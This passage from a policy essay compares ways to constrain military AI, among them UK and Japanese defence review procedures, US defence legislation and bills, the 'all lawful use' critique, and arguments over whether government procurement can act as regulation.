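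A British team buying the target-proposal system would therefore have to decide who was answerable for it before writing the contract. The team might then ask the integrator for test results on protected sites because its senior officer would not approve the project without them. This gives the buyer a reason to want the evidence, which the American guard clause did not. The assessment also applies to a particular use, so moving a model from travel forms to targeting should prompt a new assessment.

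The weakness of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, is that the ministry checks its own compliance. The approving officer belongs to an organisation that wants the system, and may have no more power to resist an urgent request than a US official has. Ministers can also change the directive without a vote in Parliament. The ministry has published too little about individual projects for outsiders to tell whether the directive has stopped any of them or changed what a supplier delivered.

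Japan's Defence Ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of defence equipment that uses AI. They set up a sequence of reviews:

1. Officials classify the equipment as high or low risk, according to how much the AI influences its destructive effect.
2. High-risk equipment goes through a legal and policy review, which asks whether it can comply with international humanitarian law and whether people remain involved. The ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.
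3. A technical review examines matters such as reliability, safety, bias and whether operators can understand and control the system.

The main attraction of these reviews is that they happen early. A project that fails the legal review should stop before the ministry has spent much on it, whereas an American acceptance test comes when the product is finished and a commander wants it. The technical review can also produce contract requirements while the design is still easy to change.

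This sequence suits a missile that the ministry develops with a manufacturer. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because the developer has finished most of the design before the ministry gets involved. Japanese officials could still review the targeting software built around a model and reject a model whose developer would not supply enough information, but they could not send the developer back to an earlier stage of training. The guidelines are also recent, and public evidence of a completed review is lacking, so they are more useful as an example of a procedure than as evidence that it works.

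The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves safety and content standards for those systems to the member states.

### What Congress has already enacted

Congress has legislated on military AI nearly every year recently, mostly by telling the department to report or to prepare something.

| Defence act | Main duty | Does it forbid a use? |
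|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | Tell Congress within 30 days about changes to Directive 3000.09 | No |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Report regularly on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | No |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Keep AI from weakening the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions | It states a policy but attaches no penalty |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Notify Congress of waivers of the directive's requirements | No |
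| Fiscal year 2026, section 1513 | Create a security framework for AI and apply it to contractors | No |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1533 | Create a framework and a team to assess AI models | No |

Reporting duties are useful because a committee that receives a report can at least ask which weapons have gone through senior review. But the naval base could build its 200,000 profiles without breaching anything in this table.

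Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the department from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon. The first two prohibitions are close to the limits Anthropic had asked for. The bill had not become law by early December.

On nuclear weapons, Congress can also ban spending, which no supplier can do. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred federal funding for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban binds the official who would authorise the work, whichever company supplied the software. Nuclear launch is also the easiest of the three subjects to legislate on, because the Pentagon says it wants to keep people in control and hardly any ordinary work comes close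 to what a ban would prohibit.

Weapons and surveillance are harder to legislate on. Legislators have the same trouble as contract negotiators in defining phrases such as "human authorisation" and "mass surveillance", and a mistake in a statute takes longer to correct than one in a contract.

The annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was the most likely way for any of this to become law. In December 2026, both chambers still had to pass the text negotiators had agreed on.

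A statute could narrow the contracts of 2026 without anyone having to renegotiate with Google or OpenAI, which is a large practical advantage. Nearly all of these contracts appear to permit lawful use, so a new legal ban would restrict what they allow on the day it took effect. Congress could also let people sue over unlawful profiles, although people who never learn about a secret programme can't sue over it.

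### When national law is a poor standard

This advantage depends on the law being good. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) give three reasons for doubt in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*. National law can fall short of international human rights law, and they point to the lack of a federal privacy law in the United States. Governments can ignore their own laws or dismantle the offices that help them comply. And a company that accepts a demand for "all lawful use" from the US government will find it harder to refuse the same demand from a more repressive government.

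One proposal is for companies to follow international human rights standards. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should already look for ways to honour those standards when national law conflicts with them. For AI developers, this would mean investigating foreseeable harm before a sale and building limits into training as well as contracts.

The argument about other countries is the strongest because it applies even to someone who fully trusts the US government. A developer can offer customers different terms, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but it has to explain why one elected government gets terms that another doesn't, and an international standard gives it a way to do that.

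As a contract term, though, "comply with human rights law" would be as hard to test as "comply with the law of armed conflict". Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an American developer that insisted on it could also be excluded. Human rights standards are more useful as a guide to what a named prohibition or a statute should contain than as wording for either.

### Can a buyer be a regulator?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can regulate AI through procurement. In a 2024 article, *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the idea a "regulatory hallucination". Public buyers seldom have the technical staff to know what to require, so they rely on standards and documents from the industry, and suppliers end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. Buyers also have a conflict of interest, because they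 want the system to work soon and cheaply, and every safeguard adds delay.

Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority that would set binding requirements for AI in the public sector and decide whether a system may be used. Tillipman reaches a similar view of contracts, but because they are private and impermanent. Sanchez-Graells's objection would still apply if every contract were public and permanent, because an office with a conflict of interest could still write bad rules.

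The precedents mostly support him. The department dropped outside cybersecurity certification to save time and money, which is the conflict he describes. It did not share its list of certified guard companies with the contracting offices that could have used it. M-26-04 lets an agency meet its basic duty by collecting documents that developers publish anyway.

His solution would be difficult to apply to the armed forces. An authority that licensed targeting software would need access to secret operations and enough standing to refuse a defence secretary during a war. The inspector general and the GAO have some of that independence, but they can only investigate and recommend. A narrower body might be feasible, such as a test centre outside the chain of command that publishes whether a system passed and leaves the decision on use to commanders. At least the office in a hurry to field the system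 would not be judging the test results.

The main argument for using purchasing power is that it is available now. Vincent says the Banks–Gillibrand bill tries to use the Pentagon's buying power to enforce safety standards and transparency before Congress passes wider AI laws. Gillibrand told her that the department was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". An independent authority might take years to create, and contracts signed before then still need terms.

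Government purchasing has changed products before. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use, and within a few years most new computers qualified. A large customer with a simple demand surely helped, though manufacturers might have made the change anyway. Anyone could check compliance with a power meter, the change cost little, and the government wanted the lower electricity bills.

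Some requirements for military AI resemble that one. The department wants a model to report signs of civilian use, because striking a school is a disaster for the department too. Testers can measure whether the model does this. The department also wants to hear quickly when someone steals a model's weights. A buyer's self-interest helps to enforce requirements like these, and waiting for legislation would waste time. The guard clause shows that the department still has to pay people to follow up.

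Sanchez-Graells's objection is much harder to answer for limits that the buyer does not want. A procurement office cannot be expected to protect 200,000 residents from its own colleagues at the naval base, and the residents have no part in the negotiation. If a supplier insists, a contract can keep such limits in place for a while, but Congress would probably have to order them, as it did with the guard rules.
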